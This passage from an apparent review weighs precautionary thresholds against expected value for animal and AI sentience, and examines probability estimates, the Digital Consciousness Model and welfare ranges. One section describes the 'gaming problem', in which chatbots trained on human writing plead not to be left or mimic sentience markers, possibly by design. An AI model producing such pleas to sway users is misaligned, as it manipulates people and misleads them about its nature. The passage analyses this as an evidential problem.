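| The being is sentient | Lose *C* | Lose *H* |
| The being is not sentient | Lose *C* | Lose nothing |

Taking the precaution costs *C* in both rows. Doing without it costs *H* with probability *p*, so the expected loss is *p* × *H*. The precaution is worth taking when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. Dividing both sides by *H* gives:

> Take the precaution if *p* > *C*/*H*

If *H* is 100, a precaution that costs 1 is worth taking at any credence above 0.01. One that costs 60 needs a credence above 0.6. One that costs 150 would need a credence above 1.5, which is impossible, so it isn't worth taking even for a being that certainly suffers.

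This agrees with the earlier comparison between under-attribution and over-attribution. If *H* is 10 and *C* is 1, failing to protect a sentient being loses a net gain of 9, while protecting a being that feels nothing wastes 1. Under-attribution is therefore nine times as bad, and the threshold is a 1 in 10 chance of sentience. The asymmetry argument couldn't provide a threshold because the ratio between the two mistakes differs from one precaution to the next.

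The same precaution for the same kind of animal can have different thresholds. For the restaurant, whose stunner lasts for 5,000 crabs, the threshold was 0.14. A pub that will kill only 500 crabs before the machine wears out would prevent at most £2,500 worth of harm for the same £3,500, so its threshold is 1.4. Crabs are just as likely to be sentient in the pub, but even a landlord who is certain that they suffer shouldn't buy the machine, and should look for something cheaper, such as a spike.

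Comparing *C* with *H* requires a common unit, which Birch doubts is possible for humans and crabs. His doubt matters less when *C*/*H* is very small. Suppose an analyst puts the ratio at 0.001 but has overestimated the harm a hundredfold. The true threshold is then 0.1, and anyone with a credence of 0.3 should still take the precaution. There is less room for error when the ratio is larger. If the analyst puts it at 0.2 and has overestimated the harm by a factor of two, the true threshold is 0.4, and the same person should no longer take the precaution.

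### Does precaution conflict with expected value?

Birch (2017) said that people who think we should never act without weighing expected costs against expected benefits will reject the precautionary principle. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought nearly the opposite was true. In *Justifying the precautionary principle with expected net-welfare maximization* (2017), he argues that the precautionary principle, properly used, never conflicts with expected value. He sees the principle as a vaguer way of making the same point, and expected value as the best justification for it.

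Ng gives the example of a friend who warns you about a bomb on your flight, based on a report that is only 10% reliable. He would change flights even if the report were only 0.1% reliable, because losing his life would be more than a thousand times as bad as the inconvenience, which means that *C*/*H* in the formula is below 0.001. Yet he accepts a risk of around 0.00001%, his rough figure for an ordinary flight with a reliable airline, since otherwise he could never fly. He also takes no precaution when buying discounted clothes that he can't try on, because a bad fit would be no great loss.

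Ng is right about a threshold that moves with the stakes. If people set the bar for each precaution at *C*/*H*, they will always act as the expected value rule recommends, because it is the same rule written differently. A fixed threshold is another matter. Suppose that the bar is 0.1, that a being above it must get any precaution that would prevent the harm, and that *H* is 100:

| Credence | Precaution costing 1 | Precaution costing 60 |
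|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Only expected value favours it | Neither rule favours it |
| 0.3 | Both rules favour it | Only the fixed threshold favours it |
| 0.7 | Both rules favour it | Both rules favour it |

By the standard of expected value, the fixed threshold requires too little when protection is cheap and too much when it is expensive. No choice of threshold avoids both problems. Lowering it to 0.01 would fix the first, but it would also require the precaution that costs 60 at a credence of 0.02, where the expected benefit is only 2.

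Birch's current framework avoids part of the conflict, because a being that passes his evidence bar gets only proportionate precautions, so a panel could reject the one that costs 60. The conflict remains for beings below the bar, which have no claim to precautions under his framework even if these would cost almost nothing. Ng objects to this feature of the 2017 version. He says that BAR and ACT should be sufficient but not necessary for protecting an animal, because waiting for a statistically significant result in at least one species of each order may be too demanding where a measure costs little compared with its benefits.

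Ng describes his alternative as going "just a little step further" than Birch, who had already argued for a low evidential bar where an outcome would be seriously bad. In Ng's version, the bar depends on how bad the outcome would be relative to the cost of preventing it. This is a bigger step than it sounds, because experts can no longer decide once whether the evidence on crabs is good enough and leave the question of costs to others, as they can under Birch's rule. They first need to know which measure the evidence is meant to justify, since the same evidence might be enough for stunning crabs but not for closing a fishery.

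Ng's claim also depends on the words "properly used". He applies the precautionary principle to bombs and not to bargain clothes because expected value favours caution only about the bombs. If every application that expected value opposes counts as improper, the two principles can't conflict, but only because he has defined one in terms of the other. Precaution in Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's stricter sense does conflict with expected value, since it sometimes recommends a precaution when *p* is below *C*/*H*.

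Ng argues that we should adopt cheap measures to reduce animal suffering, such as larger cages for chickens. He is fairly confident that the relevant probability of suffering is between 0.00001% and 90%. Larger cages would cost so little compared with the suffering they prevent that only a probability well below about 0.01% would justify doing nothing, and he argues that the true figure is much more likely to be above 0.01% than below it.

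His conclusion doesn't need that last claim, because expected value depends on the average. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the right figure for some animal is 0.001%, and 10% confident that it is 50%. The figure is probably below the 0.01% threshold, but the average is about 5%, which is 500 times the threshold. Cheap measures can therefore be worth taking even for someone who thinks an animal very probably feels nothing.

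But when Ng turns to fish and invertebrates, he says that precaution calls for assuming they could suffer unless someone shows with virtual certainty that they couldn't. This follows only for measures that cost little or nothing. By Ng's own reasoning, a government that assumed shrimps could suffer when deciding whether to chill them should work out the threshold for that assumption again before deciding whether to abolish shrimp farming, which would cost much more.

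### Pigs, shrimps and nematodes

The two rules differ more when people have to choose between several kinds of being than when they consider one at a time. Suppose a charity can afford only one of three projects, which all cost the same. It measures benefits in pig-equivalents, where one unit is the benefit the pig project would bring to one sentient pig. The numbers here are invented. A real charity would have to estimate each animal's probability of sentience from evidence about that animal, and the size of the benefits by comparing the animals' welfare.

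| Project | Number of animals | Chance of sentience | Effect on each if sentient | Expected benefit | Passes a threshold of 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 1,000 | 0.98 | 1 | 980 | Yes |
| Shrimps | 200,000 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 2,400 | Yes |
| Nematodes | 10 billion | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 5,000 | No |

The expected value rule ranks the nematodes first, the shrimps second and the pigs last, which is the reverse of their order by chance of sentience. A threshold of 0.05 admits pigs and shrimps and excludes nematodes. It gives the charity no reason to prefer pigs to shrimps or shrimps to pigs, so the trustees must find some other way to choose. The rules also respond differently when the facts change:

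| Change to the example | Threshold of 0.05 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| The effect on each shrimp falls from 0.03 to 0.003 | No change | Shrimps drop to 240, below pigs |
| The chance that shrimps are sentient falls from 0.4 to 0.1 | No change | Shrimps drop to 600, below pigs |
| The chance that shrimps are sentient falls from 0.051 to 0.049 | Shrimps lose all protection | Shrimps drop from 306 to 294 |
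| The pig project reaches 6,000 pigs | No change | Pigs rise to 5,880, above nematodes |
| The chance that nematodes are sentient rises to 0.06 | Nematodes gain protection | Nematodes rise from 5,000 to 60,000, but were already first |

In the first row, researchers have learned that the project does only a tenth as much for each shrimp as they had thought. That is a good reason to help the pigs instead, but it has no bearing on whether shrimps are sentient, so it can't affect whether *p* meets the threshold. The same is true of the number of pigs. In the third row, the threshold rule produces too large a change, since hardly anything about the shrimps has changed.

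A threshold rule could rank the projects if every being that passed counted as if it were certainly sentient, as Sebo's precautionary principle requires. The pigs would then score 1,000 and the shrimps 6,000. The rule could still rank beings that pass the threshold differently than expected value does. If the effect on each shrimp were 0.01, the shrimps would score 2,000 under the precautionary principle, and the charity would choose them over the pigs. By expected value that would be the wrong choice, because the shrimps' 0.4 chance of sentience reduces their score to 800, below the pigs' 980.

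One clear advantage of the threshold rule here is that it needs so little information. The trustees can apply it to shrimps as soon as they agree that *p* is above 0.05, even if they have no idea how the suffering of a shrimp compares with that of a pig. Suppose the effect on each shrimp could be anything from 0.003 to 0.3. The expected value of the project then ranges from 240 to 24,000, so shrimps could come last or first, but the threshold verdict stays the same. A stable verdict isn't necessarily a good one, but a law that protected shrimps one year but not the next, because someone revised a guess about *e*, would be hard to obey.

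Another difficulty is that the choice of pigs as the unit can matter a great deal when the exchange rate between pigs, shrimps and people is uncertain. If the rate were known, the choice wouldn't matter. An online post, *solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, warns that fixing the value of human welfare tends to favour animals more than fixing the value of animal welfare does. The table avoids this problem only because it gives a single figure for each effect.

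Real populations show a pattern similar to the reversed order in the invented example. Clatterbuck cites estimates that farming kills 300 million cows, 70 billion chickens, 300 to 620 billion shrimps and more than a trillion insects each year. The animals least likely to be sentient tend to be the most numerous, so unless their probabilities of sentience are tiny, their numbers can more than make up for the lower probability. Sebo gives nematodes a low but non-zero probability of sentience, and adds that by one estimate they have more neurons in total than any other kind of animal.

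Expected value can also favour beings that are both numerous and very likely to be sentient. Clatterbuck adds a third project to those for shrimps and people. It would raise the welfare of a million chickens from −1 each to 1. With a 0.9 chance that chickens are sentient, its expected gain is 1,800,000, compared with 100,000 for the shrimps and 40,000 for the people.

Sebo suggests that we consider every being with a non-negligible chance of mattering, and give priority to those more likely to matter, all else being equal. This apparent compromise between the two rules doesn't settle which animals the charity's trustees should help, because all else is far from equal. The pigs are the most likely to matter, but the nematodes are by far the most numerous. In his later comparison with Birch, Sebo notes that people can agree on giving some consideration above a 1 in 1,000 chance while leaving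 open whether a higher chance earns more. Nematodes, at 0.005, would pass that threshold. Whether the charity should spend its money on them, given that they almost certainly feel nothing, still depends on how to treat small probabilities.

### What else the money could do

The charity's choice also shows that *C* must include the good that people give up when they choose one precaution over another, which Knutsson and Munthe call "the price of precaution." On their view, someone justifying a precaution must show that it has more in its favor than the other precautions available, including precautions for different animals and research into which animals are sentient.

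The formula *p* > *C*/*H* can take this into account if *C* includes the benefit of the best alternative. The shrimp project would do 6,000 units of good if shrimps are sentient, so *H* is 6,000. If the only alternative is the pig project, the charity gives up an expected 980 units by choosing shrimps. The threshold is then 980 ÷ 6,000, or about 0.16, and shrimps pass it at 0.4. If the nematode project is also available, the charity gives up 5,000, the threshold rises to about 0.83, and shrimps fail. The threshold rises because the charity has a better alternative, although the evidence about shrimp sentience is unchanged.

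This makes the moving threshold an awkward test of whether an animal deserves protection at all. A cook can't defend boiling shrimps alive by pointing out that the money needed to chill them could help worms instead, unless it would actually be spent that way. If it wouldn't, the benefit to worms doesn't belong in *C*.

Knutsson and Munthe find arguments for specific precautions most convincing when people have already settled most of the decision, so that few alternatives compete with the precaution. For example, the entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood insisted that his students anaesthetise insects before potentially painful experiments. The class was going to take place anyway, and applying cold or carbon dioxide took only a few extra minutes. Similarly, someone who is going to buy either a silk tie or a synthetic one should arguably choose the synthetic one, in case silkworms can suffer. Converting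 a lawn to gravel for the sake of the insects in it is much harder to justify, because the same time and money could do many other things.

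## Estimating the probability of sentience

A charity that follows the expected value rule needs real estimates to replace the invented probabilities for pigs, shrimps and nematodes, and a legislator with a numerical threshold must at least know whether an animal's probability of sentience is above or below it. Researchers have two main ways to estimate this probability. They can work out what each theory of sentience implies about the animal and average the results, or they can start from a prior (a credence held before looking at the evidence) and revise it for each marker of sentience they find.

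### Averaging over theories

An average over theories weights each theory by how credible it is:

> *p* = the sum, over all theories, of (credence in the theory) × (chance that the being is sentient if the theory is true)

Suppose a biologist divides her credence about crabs among three groups of theories:

- She gives 0.5 to theories on which only vertebrates can feel anything, so crabs have no chance.
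- She gives 0.4 to theories on which any brain that does certain jobs can feel, and she thinks there is a 0.7 chance that a crab's brain does those jobs.
- She gives 0.1 to theories that require an animal to represent its own mental states, and she thinks there is a 0.2 chance that crabs do.

Her probability that crabs are sentient is 0 + 0.28 + 0.02, or 0.3. If a colleague persuades her to move 0.2 of her credence from the second group of theories to the first, it falls to 0.16, although she has learned nothing new about crabs. Whatever she learns about crab brains, her probability can't go above 0.5 unless she changes her mind about the theories, because half her credence is in theories that rule crabs out.

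Long and colleagues' argument about AI leads to a similar calculation. An AI system will matter morally by about 2035 if consciousness is enough for moral standing, if certain computational features are enough for consciousness, and if some system has those features by then. Someone who gives each condition a 25% chance gets 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 2%, while someone who gives them 90%, 50% and 50% gets 22.5%. Both results are far above Sebo and Long's threshold of 1 in 1,000.

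Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps hold. The last two are easy to get wrong because more demanding features are more plausibly sufficient for consciousness, but engineers are less likely to build a system with them soon. The product is also closer to a probability of consciousness than of sentience, since a conscious system might never feel anything good or bad.

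### Updating on markers

Revising a prior is easiest with odds. A credence of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9. Suppose that 90% of sentient beings have a certain marker and only 30% of non-sentient beings do. The marker is three times as common among sentient beings, so its likelihood ratio is 3. Finding the marker multiplies the odds by 3, which makes them 3 to 9, or a credence of 0.25.

If five such markers are independent, they multiply the odds of sentience by 3 five times, or by 243. This raises the odds from 1:9 to 27:1, and the credence that the animal is sentient from 0.1 to about 0.96.

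But independence is a strong condition, because it requires that among sentient beings, having one marker makes an animal no more likely to have another, and that the same holds among non-sentient beings. Suppose instead that all five markers appear in every animal with a certain kind of learning, and in no others. Finding the first marker then shows that the animal can learn in this way, and finding the other four adds no evidence, so the credence stays at 0.25.

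Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, illustrate this mistake with Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. Real markers are rarely that closely connected, but they are rarely independent either. Among Birch's eight criteria, for instance, an animal can't have nerve pathways from its nociceptors to its brain unless it has nociceptors. Someone who finds five markers could therefore defend almost any probability between 0.25 and 0.96, depending on how much they think the markers overlap.

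The Bayesian statistics that Seth and Dienes recommended in their commentary on Birch can distinguish a negative result from an uninformative one. If an experiment finds no significant sign that crabs weigh shocks against shells, crabs may not do so, or the experimenter may have tested too few to tell. A Bayesian analysis can give a likelihood ratio well below 1 in the first case and close to 1 in the second. Fischer and colleagues wanted the eight criteria to make this distinction.

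The statistics can establish whether crabs have the marker, but not how strongly the marker supports sentience. Measuring that would require counting how often the marker occurs among animals known to be sentient and among animals known not to be, and nobody has such a sample. The likelihood ratio of 3 in the example therefore has to come from somebody's judgement.

### Rethink Priorities' figures for animals

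Rethink Priorities has published probabilities of sentience for eighteen kinds of animal. In *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, Duffy explains how she calculated them. Contractors read the research and judged how likely each animal was to have each marker of sentience. A program turned these judgements into probabilities, so that "likely yes" became a number between 0.75 and 1. It then used the probabilities to simulate, 10,000 times, whether each animal had each marker.

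The program compared each animal's total with the total for processes that sometimes run unconsciously in humans. The animal's probability of sentience rose above its prior if its total was higher, and fell below the prior if its total was lower. The program made this comparison because, if people can learn a simple association without being aware of it, a fly's learning one is little evidence that the fly feels.

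| Animal | Average prior | Average after the evidence | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.74 to 0.99 |
| Chickens | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.63 to 0.99 |
| Octopuses | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.44 to 0.99 |
| Salmon | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.08 to 0.91 |
| Crabs | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.85 |
| Fruit flies | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.07 to 0.92 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.08 to 0.57 |
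| Nematodes (*C. elegans*) | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0 to 0.27 |

The estimates for most of these animals stayed close to their priors, partly because Duffy weakened the effect of the evidence by raising the ratio of the two totals to the power of ¼. She calls this choice somewhat arbitrary and says that ½ or ⅙ would be equally justified. If the formula multiplies the prior by the result, the probability for an animal with a prior of 0.3 and twice the total of unconscious human processing would rise to about 0.36 with an exponent of ¼ and to 0.42 with ½.

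The priors therefore largely determine the estimated probabilities of sentience, and they come from estimates that three Rethink Priorities researchers made in 2019. For one researcher, Duffy used as priors the probabilities that the researcher had reached after considering evidence. If some of that evidence also went into the markers, the calculation counts it twice.

Five animals had no estimates from 2019, so Duffy gave them the priors of similar animals. Salmon got the crabs' prior, which helps explain why the study estimates that salmon are about as likely to be sentient as crabs. Shrimps weren't in the study. When Duffy later needed a probability for them, she used the crabs' prior without revising it, so the figure is based on no evidence about shrimps beyond their resemblance to crabs.

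Duffy also warns that the figures for invertebrates may be too low, because the program treated every marker judged "unknown" as absent. Black soldier flies and fruit flies started from the same prior estimates, but the final estimate was 0.45 for fruit flies and 0.29 for black soldier flies. Some of the gap may exist only because scientists have studied fruit flies for over a century, while nobody has tested black soldier flies for the same abilities.

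### The Digital Consciousness Model

Shiller and colleagues, most of whom also work at Rethink Priorities, combine the two methods. Their model estimates the probability of consciousness, so the probability of sentience could be lower. It contains thirteen "stances" on what makes a system conscious. Some are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Others are looser, such as the view that a system is conscious if dealing with it feels like dealing with a person.

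Each stance specifies which general features, such as attention or intelligence, are evidence of consciousness, and how strong that evidence is. A further 206 indicators, such as being made of carbon compounds and doing well at abstract visual puzzles, are evidence for the features. If a feature strongly supports consciousness and rarely occurs without it, its presence multiplies the odds of consciousness by about 6.7 and its absence by 0.3. For a weak feature, the multipliers are about 1.2 if it is present and 0.88 if it is absent.

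This structure partly prevents double counting. Ten signs that a system models itself can at most establish that one feature, which the model then counts once. But the model still treats features as independent, which Shiller and colleagues consider unrealistic.

The team ran the model on humans, chickens, the leading large language models (LLMs) of 2024, and ELIZA, a scripted chatbot from the 1960s. Sixteen experts answered all or part of a survey about LLMs, and two answered a survey about chickens. The team supplied the answers for humans and ELIZA. Every system started with a prior of 1/6.

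| System | Average of the stances, weighted equally | Lowest and highest stance |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 | 0.60 and 0.96 |
| Chickens | 0.47 | 0.20 and 0.82 |
| 2024 LLMs | 0.08 | 0.02 and 0.57 |
| ELIZA | 0.006 | Highest 0.03 |

The evidence lowered the probability for LLMs, though far less than for ELIZA. The estimate of 0.08 may not apply to the systems people use now, because it isn't based on any data about later reasoning models.

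Shiller and colleagues also weighted the stances by how plausible thirteen consciousness experts found them. This raised the estimate for chickens to 0.49 and left the other estimates unchanged. The experts disagreed so much that their averaged ratings gave the stances similar weights. The weights also don't change with the results. One stance gave humans a probability of only 0.60. Shiller and colleagues accept that such a low result might be a reason to doubt a stance, but this one keeps the same weight when the model assesses chickens.

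Whether a system passes a very low bar may also depend on how willing people are to give stances very small weights. According to a comment on *Digital Consciousness Model results and key takeaways*, people usually give every stance at least a tenth of an equal share. With thirteen stances, that minimum is about 0.008. The stance most favourable to LLMs gives them a probability of 0.57, so even someone who thought that stance nearly worthless would get 0.004 from it alone, which passes a bar of 1 in 1,000.

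Shiller and colleagues warn readers not to take the estimate of 0.08 for LLMs at face value, because it depends heavily on the prior. They chose a prior of 1/6 partly because it makes differences between systems easy to see. Raising the prior to 0.5 increases the estimate for humans from 0.85 to 0.95. Shiller and colleagues are more confident in the direction and strength of the evidence, and in the ranking of the systems, which stayed the same under every prior they used.

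Neither a precautionary threshold nor expected value can be applied using only a ranking of which beings are more likely to be sentient. Knowing that chickens are more likely to be conscious than LLMs doesn't show whether either passes a threshold, or how much weight to give their interests. The ranking can still expose inconsistency. For example, a company that took precautions for its chatbots while buying eggs from caged hens would need to justify the difference.

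### Markers that only humans can confirm

Fischer and colleagues note that marker methods often argue by analogy with humans. We know that people are sentient, and they can report which stimuli they felt and which they missed. Researchers can use those reports to learn which kinds of processing usually accompany experience in humans. Other species can't give such reports, so researchers can't check in the same way whether the connection holds for them.

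Forecasters usually test a model on cases they have held back, by comparing its predictions with what happened. Shiller and colleagues can't do this, because nobody can observe whether a chicken is conscious. Instead, they check whether the results look sensible. That is a fair test for humans, but for chickens it compares the model's results with the opinions the model was supposed to improve.

Even judgments about the indicators can depend on theory. One indicator is whether a system systematically prefers certain activities. An expert who thinks preferences require feelings may say that a chatbot has none, while another may count any stable pattern of choices as a preference. If those answers follow from what each expert already believes about machine consciousness, the survey data used in the model will reflect that same disagreement.

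AI systems raise a further difficulty, which Birch calls the gaming problem. Companies train chatbots on enormous amounts of human writing, including descriptions of pain, pleas for mercy and discussions of how to tell whether a machine is conscious. A chatbot can learn from this writing to produce the markers of sentience. This can happen without anyone intending it, though a designer could also do it deliberately to make a product seem sentient.

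Behaviour is weaker evidence of sentience when non-sentient systems are also likely to show it. Suppose 90% of sentient systems would beg a user not to leave, but only 30% of non-sentient ones would. The likelihood ratio is 3, so begging raises a credence in sentience from 0.1 to 0.25. If training on human conversations led 90% of non-sentient systems to beg too, the ratio would fall to 1 and begging would leave the credence at 0.1. Denials lose their value in the same way, because a chatbot trained to say that it has no feelings will say so whether or not it has them.

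Birch recommends discounting any marker that we have reason to think a system has gamed. This makes some of the Digital Consciousness Model's results look weaker. The stance most favourable to LLMs is based on cognitive complexity, and another that raised their probability is based on resemblance to a person. Shiller and colleagues say that both rely on observable behaviour, the kind of evidence most open to gaming. LLMs did worse on stances based on how the system produces the behaviour.

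Birch prefers to look for deep computational markers, which are features of a system's internal processing that a theory connects with sentience. He proposes treating an AI system as a sentience candidate if it shows signs of having learned such features without anyone building them in. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* describes a possible example. Anthropic researchers asked the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting deeply. The model printed only the numbers, but the researchers detected words such as "half way" and "done" inside it. They argued that these words occupied something like a global workspace, from which other parts of the network could draw information.

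Evidence that a chatbot has a global workspace is harder to fake than a plea, because a chatbot can't acquire a workspace by repeating descriptions of one. But this evidence matters only to someone who gives some credence to global workspace theory and thinks a workspace in a computer would do what one in a brain does.

### McClelland's objection

The philosopher McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, denies that we have evidence for that last step. He imagines an AI system that works on the same principles as current ones but has every marker that supporters of machine consciousness ask for. His argument is as follows:

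We have no explanation of why any physical or computational process comes with experience. Without one, we can't justify a verdict on whether this AI system is conscious, so we should be agnostic.

Global workspace theory illustrates the second step. Experiments on people may show that information in a workspace is conscious in living organisms. But a workspace may be enough for consciousness wherever it occurs, or it may produce consciousness only with the help of something biological. Both hypotheses predict the same results in experiments on organisms. McClelland says the evidence hits an "epistemic wall" when anyone tries to extend it to AI.

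In Bayesian terms, a result that both hypotheses predict equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it can't change anyone's credence between them. Someone who began with a credence of 0.3 that the right computation is enough for consciousness still has that credence after every such experiment. If she thinks there is an even chance that a new system performs the right computation, its probability of consciousness is 0.15, ignoring other routes to consciousness. Finding that it does perform the computation raises this to 0.3, and finding that it doesn't lowers it to zero. Markers can therefore change her estimate for an AI system, but they can't raise it above her initial credence that the right computation is enough, which the experiments didn't test.

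McClelland can be agnostic about his imagined system and still think agnosticism about current AI would be unnecessarily cautious, because the absence of markers of consciousness can count against a system even if their presence could never establish that it is conscious.

McClelland allows cautious conclusions about octopuses, but it isn't clear that he can justify them. Experiments on humans can't rule out that consciousness needs something found only in vertebrate brains, so the evidence also seems too limited to settle the question for octopuses. Octopuses have neurons and living bodies, which makes the inference easier to support, but that is a difference of degree unless biology matters in a way that vertebrate anatomy doesn't, which is part of the dispute.

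*The state of AI consciousness research* takes a more hopeful view. It assumes that researchers can study AI consciousness without first explaining why experience exists, because methods from cognitive science can already narrow the range of plausible answers. This is compatible with much of what McClelland says, since research could rule out many systems without changing the upper limit on the probability of sentience for the rest.

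McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, turns the argument against thresholds. Any estimate for an AI system will have a large margin of error, so we often can't say with confidence which side of a threshold the system is on. He adds that people can't even agree on how uncertain they are. Some confidently rule out consciousness in current LLMs, and others think the question is open. A ban on creating AI whose consciousness is uncertain would therefore need a line that is itself in dispute. (His own solution is to ask a more tractable question, whether an AI has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious.)

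A large margin of error is a problem only if the threshold lies inside it. Suppose reasonable people put the imagined system's probability of sentience anywhere from 0.05 to 0.6. They would disagree about whether it passes a threshold of 0.2, but they would all agree that it passes Sebo and Long's threshold of 0.001. For current chatbots, where some people's credence is close to zero, even 0.001 may fall inside the disputed range.

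### Ranges in place of single numbers

One response to deep uncertainty is to spread credence over many theories. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes McClelland's agnosticism as advice to do this with theories at several levels, from computation to biology. But spreading credence still produces an exact probability. McClelland says he does not mean that the evidence for and against is evenly balanced. If his problem is that the evidence doesn't bear on the question, he has no reason to choose 0.3 over 0.2 or 0.5.

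An imprecise credence is a range that stands in for a single number. Someone with an imprecise credence treats every value in the range as one that the evidence permits, and revises each of them separately when new evidence arrives. The strength of evidence that Shiller and colleagues report can show how this works, starting from every prior between 0.01 and 0.5:

| System | Likelihood ratio | Result from a prior of 0.01 | Result from a prior of 0.5 |
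|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 28 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| Chickens | 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| 2024 LLMs | 0.43 | 0.004 | 0.30 |

(These results are approximate. Averaging over stances makes the overall likelihood ratio change with the prior, which is why the model's own result for humans at 0.5 was 0.95.)

Anyone who starts with the same prior for chickens and LLMs ends up with a higher probability of consciousness for chickens. The ranges for the two overlap, so they don't show this on their own.

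The width of a probability range can also show how much people know about an animal. A biologist might put the probability that crabs are sentient between 0.05 and 0.2, but give a range of 0 to 0.6 for a marine worm that few people have studied.

She then needs to decide how cautious to be about each animal. Carranza Pinedo (2026), in *How precaution should track uncertainty in animal sentience judgements*, addresses this relationship between uncertainty and precaution. With a threshold of 0.3, the biologist could apply at least these rules:

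- Protect an animal if the top of its range passes. The worm gets protection and the crab doesn't, because less is known about the worm. If research then narrows the worm's range to between 0 and 0.1, it loses protection, so its defenders have a reason not to fund the research.
- Protect an animal only if the bottom of its range passes. Neither animal gets protection, and an industry that harms worms benefits from keeping them unstudied.
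- Follow the threshold where the whole range is on one side of it, and otherwise look for more evidence. The crab fails and the worm becomes a subject for research.

Under the last rule, a lack of evidence counts neither for nor against attributing sentience. The rule resembles Birch's separate category for investigation priorities, but it doesn't cover how to treat the worms during the research. If the research can't determine whether they are sentient, as McClelland expects for AI, the interim decision could last indefinitely.

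### Which rule suffers more from bad estimates

A threshold rule can work with a very poor estimate if the threshold is far enough away from it. Duffy's range for the probability that crabs are sentient runs from 0.08 to 0.85. If the threshold is 0.05, crabs get full protection wherever in that range the right figure lies, but if it is 0.15, the range is too wide to determine whether they get full protection or none.

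The expected value rule needs a figure for the credence, but a rough one can be enough to decide on a single cheap precaution. In the stunner example, with £5 at stake for each crab, moving the credence from 0.43 to 0.33 lowers the expected benefit from £2.15 to £1.65, which is still more than the 70p cost of stunning. The decision can change when people don't know the credence to within a factor of ten. Over the whole of Duffy's range, the benefit runs from about 40p, which is less than the cost of stunning, to £4.25.

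Errors in the probability of sentience matter most when someone has to rank different animals. In the charity example, if the animals were certain to be sentient, the shrimp project would produce 6,000 units of benefit and the nematode project 1,000,000. An error of 0.01 in the probability therefore changes the shrimp project's score by 60 and the nematode project's by 10,000, which is more than ten times the pig project's total score of 980. The less likely a being is to be sentient, the more accurate its probability has to be, and the evidence is thinnest for animals like nematodes.

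Duffy's average probability of sentience for nematodes is 0.068, but the median is only 0.004, because a minority of the simulations gave much higher values. The expected value rule uses the average, which would give the nematode project a score of 68,000. With the median, the score would be 4,000. The choice also affects a threshold rule, since nematodes meet a threshold of 0.05 only if the average is used.

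The threshold rule is safer than the expected value rule when probability estimates are bad, provided people agree on a threshold outside the range of plausible estimates. In the charity's case, this advantage is smaller than it looks. The expected value rule leads to more mistakes there partly because it ranks the animals, which is harder than only deciding which ones pass the threshold.

A comment on *Discussions of P(sentience) of small animals miss the point* suggests assuming that all animals are sentient and focusing on how much each can feel. This is a reasonable shortcut for shrimps, because raising their probability of sentience from 0.4 to 1 multiplies their score by 2.5, while the uncertainty about how much the project would help each shrimp could change it a hundredfold. But for nematodes, whose probability is 0.005, the same assumption would multiply the score by 200.

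## Comparing welfare between different kinds of beings

Someone who is certain that two animals are sentient may still not know which to help. In *The problem of interspecies welfare comparisons*, Browning imagines a zoo manager who can afford either new logs for ten lungfish to shelter under or a heated rock for one lion to lie on in cold weather. A manager who gives both species a probability of sentience of 1 still needs to know how much a log benefits a lungfish compared with how much a warm rock benefits a lion.

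That comparison is still needed when one group is far larger than the other. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Aversion in Wild Animal Welfare* describes a hypothetical project for wild marine arthropods, such as krill and sea spiders, of which there are about 10²⁰. The project would reach 1 in 10,000 of them and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working. The example assumes that every animal helped gains 1 unit, so the project's expected value is 10¹² units, compared with 2.3 × 10¹¹ for a project certain to help all 230 billion farmed shrimps. But if each wild arthropod gained less than 0.23 of what a shrimp gained, the shrimp project would have the higher expected value.

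### What a welfare range measures

A being's welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst it can feel at any one time. For a pig, Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* suggests the difference between full health on a farm sanctuary and a botched slaughter. Researchers usually state the range relative to a human's, so a range of 0.5 means that the animal's best and worst feelings are half as far apart as ours. What an animal "can" feel needs some limit, because a mouse with human feelings is logically possible. *Moral Weight Explainer*, a guide to Rethink Priorities' work, counts only experiences that an animal with that body and mind could plausibly have.

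A welfare range measures how much a being's welfare can vary, not its moral status. Someone who thinks human pain matters more than equal pain in a pig can accept that a pig's welfare range is half a human's and still give the pig's interests less than half the weight.

Rethink Priorities multiplies an animal's welfare range by its lifespan to estimate how much welfare it can have over its life, which the range alone doesn't show. An animal with a range of 0.5 that lives for 10 years has a sixteenth of the capacity for welfare of a human who lives for 80. So a range of a third for chickens wouldn't mean that three chickens are worth one person.

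The range makes it possible to convert a judgement about one species into a unit that covers others. Rethink Priorities gives an example with invented figures:

- A human's welfare runs from −50 to 50 and a chicken's from −5 to 5, so the chicken's range is 0.1.
- A caged hen is halfway from neutral to her worst state, at −2.5. Without a cage she would be a quarter of the way there, at −1.25.
- Leaving the cage therefore gains her 1.25 units. A human in full health is at 50, so a year of this is worth 0.025 of a healthy human year.

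Health economists call a lost year of healthy life a disability-adjusted life year (DALY), and many charities already use DALYs to compare projects that help people.

The example assumes symmetry, meaning that an animal's worst state is as far below neutral as its best is above it. If a chicken's welfare ran from −9 to 1, her range would still be 0.1, but leaving the cage would gain her 2.25 units, or 0.045 of a healthy human year. (Rethink Priorities prints 0.225 for a similar case in which humans run from 0 to 100, but those figures give 0.0225.)

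### How the Moral Weight Project reached its figures

Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project ran from May 2021 to February 2023 and estimated welfare ranges for eleven kinds of farmed animal. Fischer, the philosopher who led the project, published the results in *Rethink Priorities’ Welfare Range Estimates* (2023) and edited a book about the method, *Weighing animal welfare* (2024).

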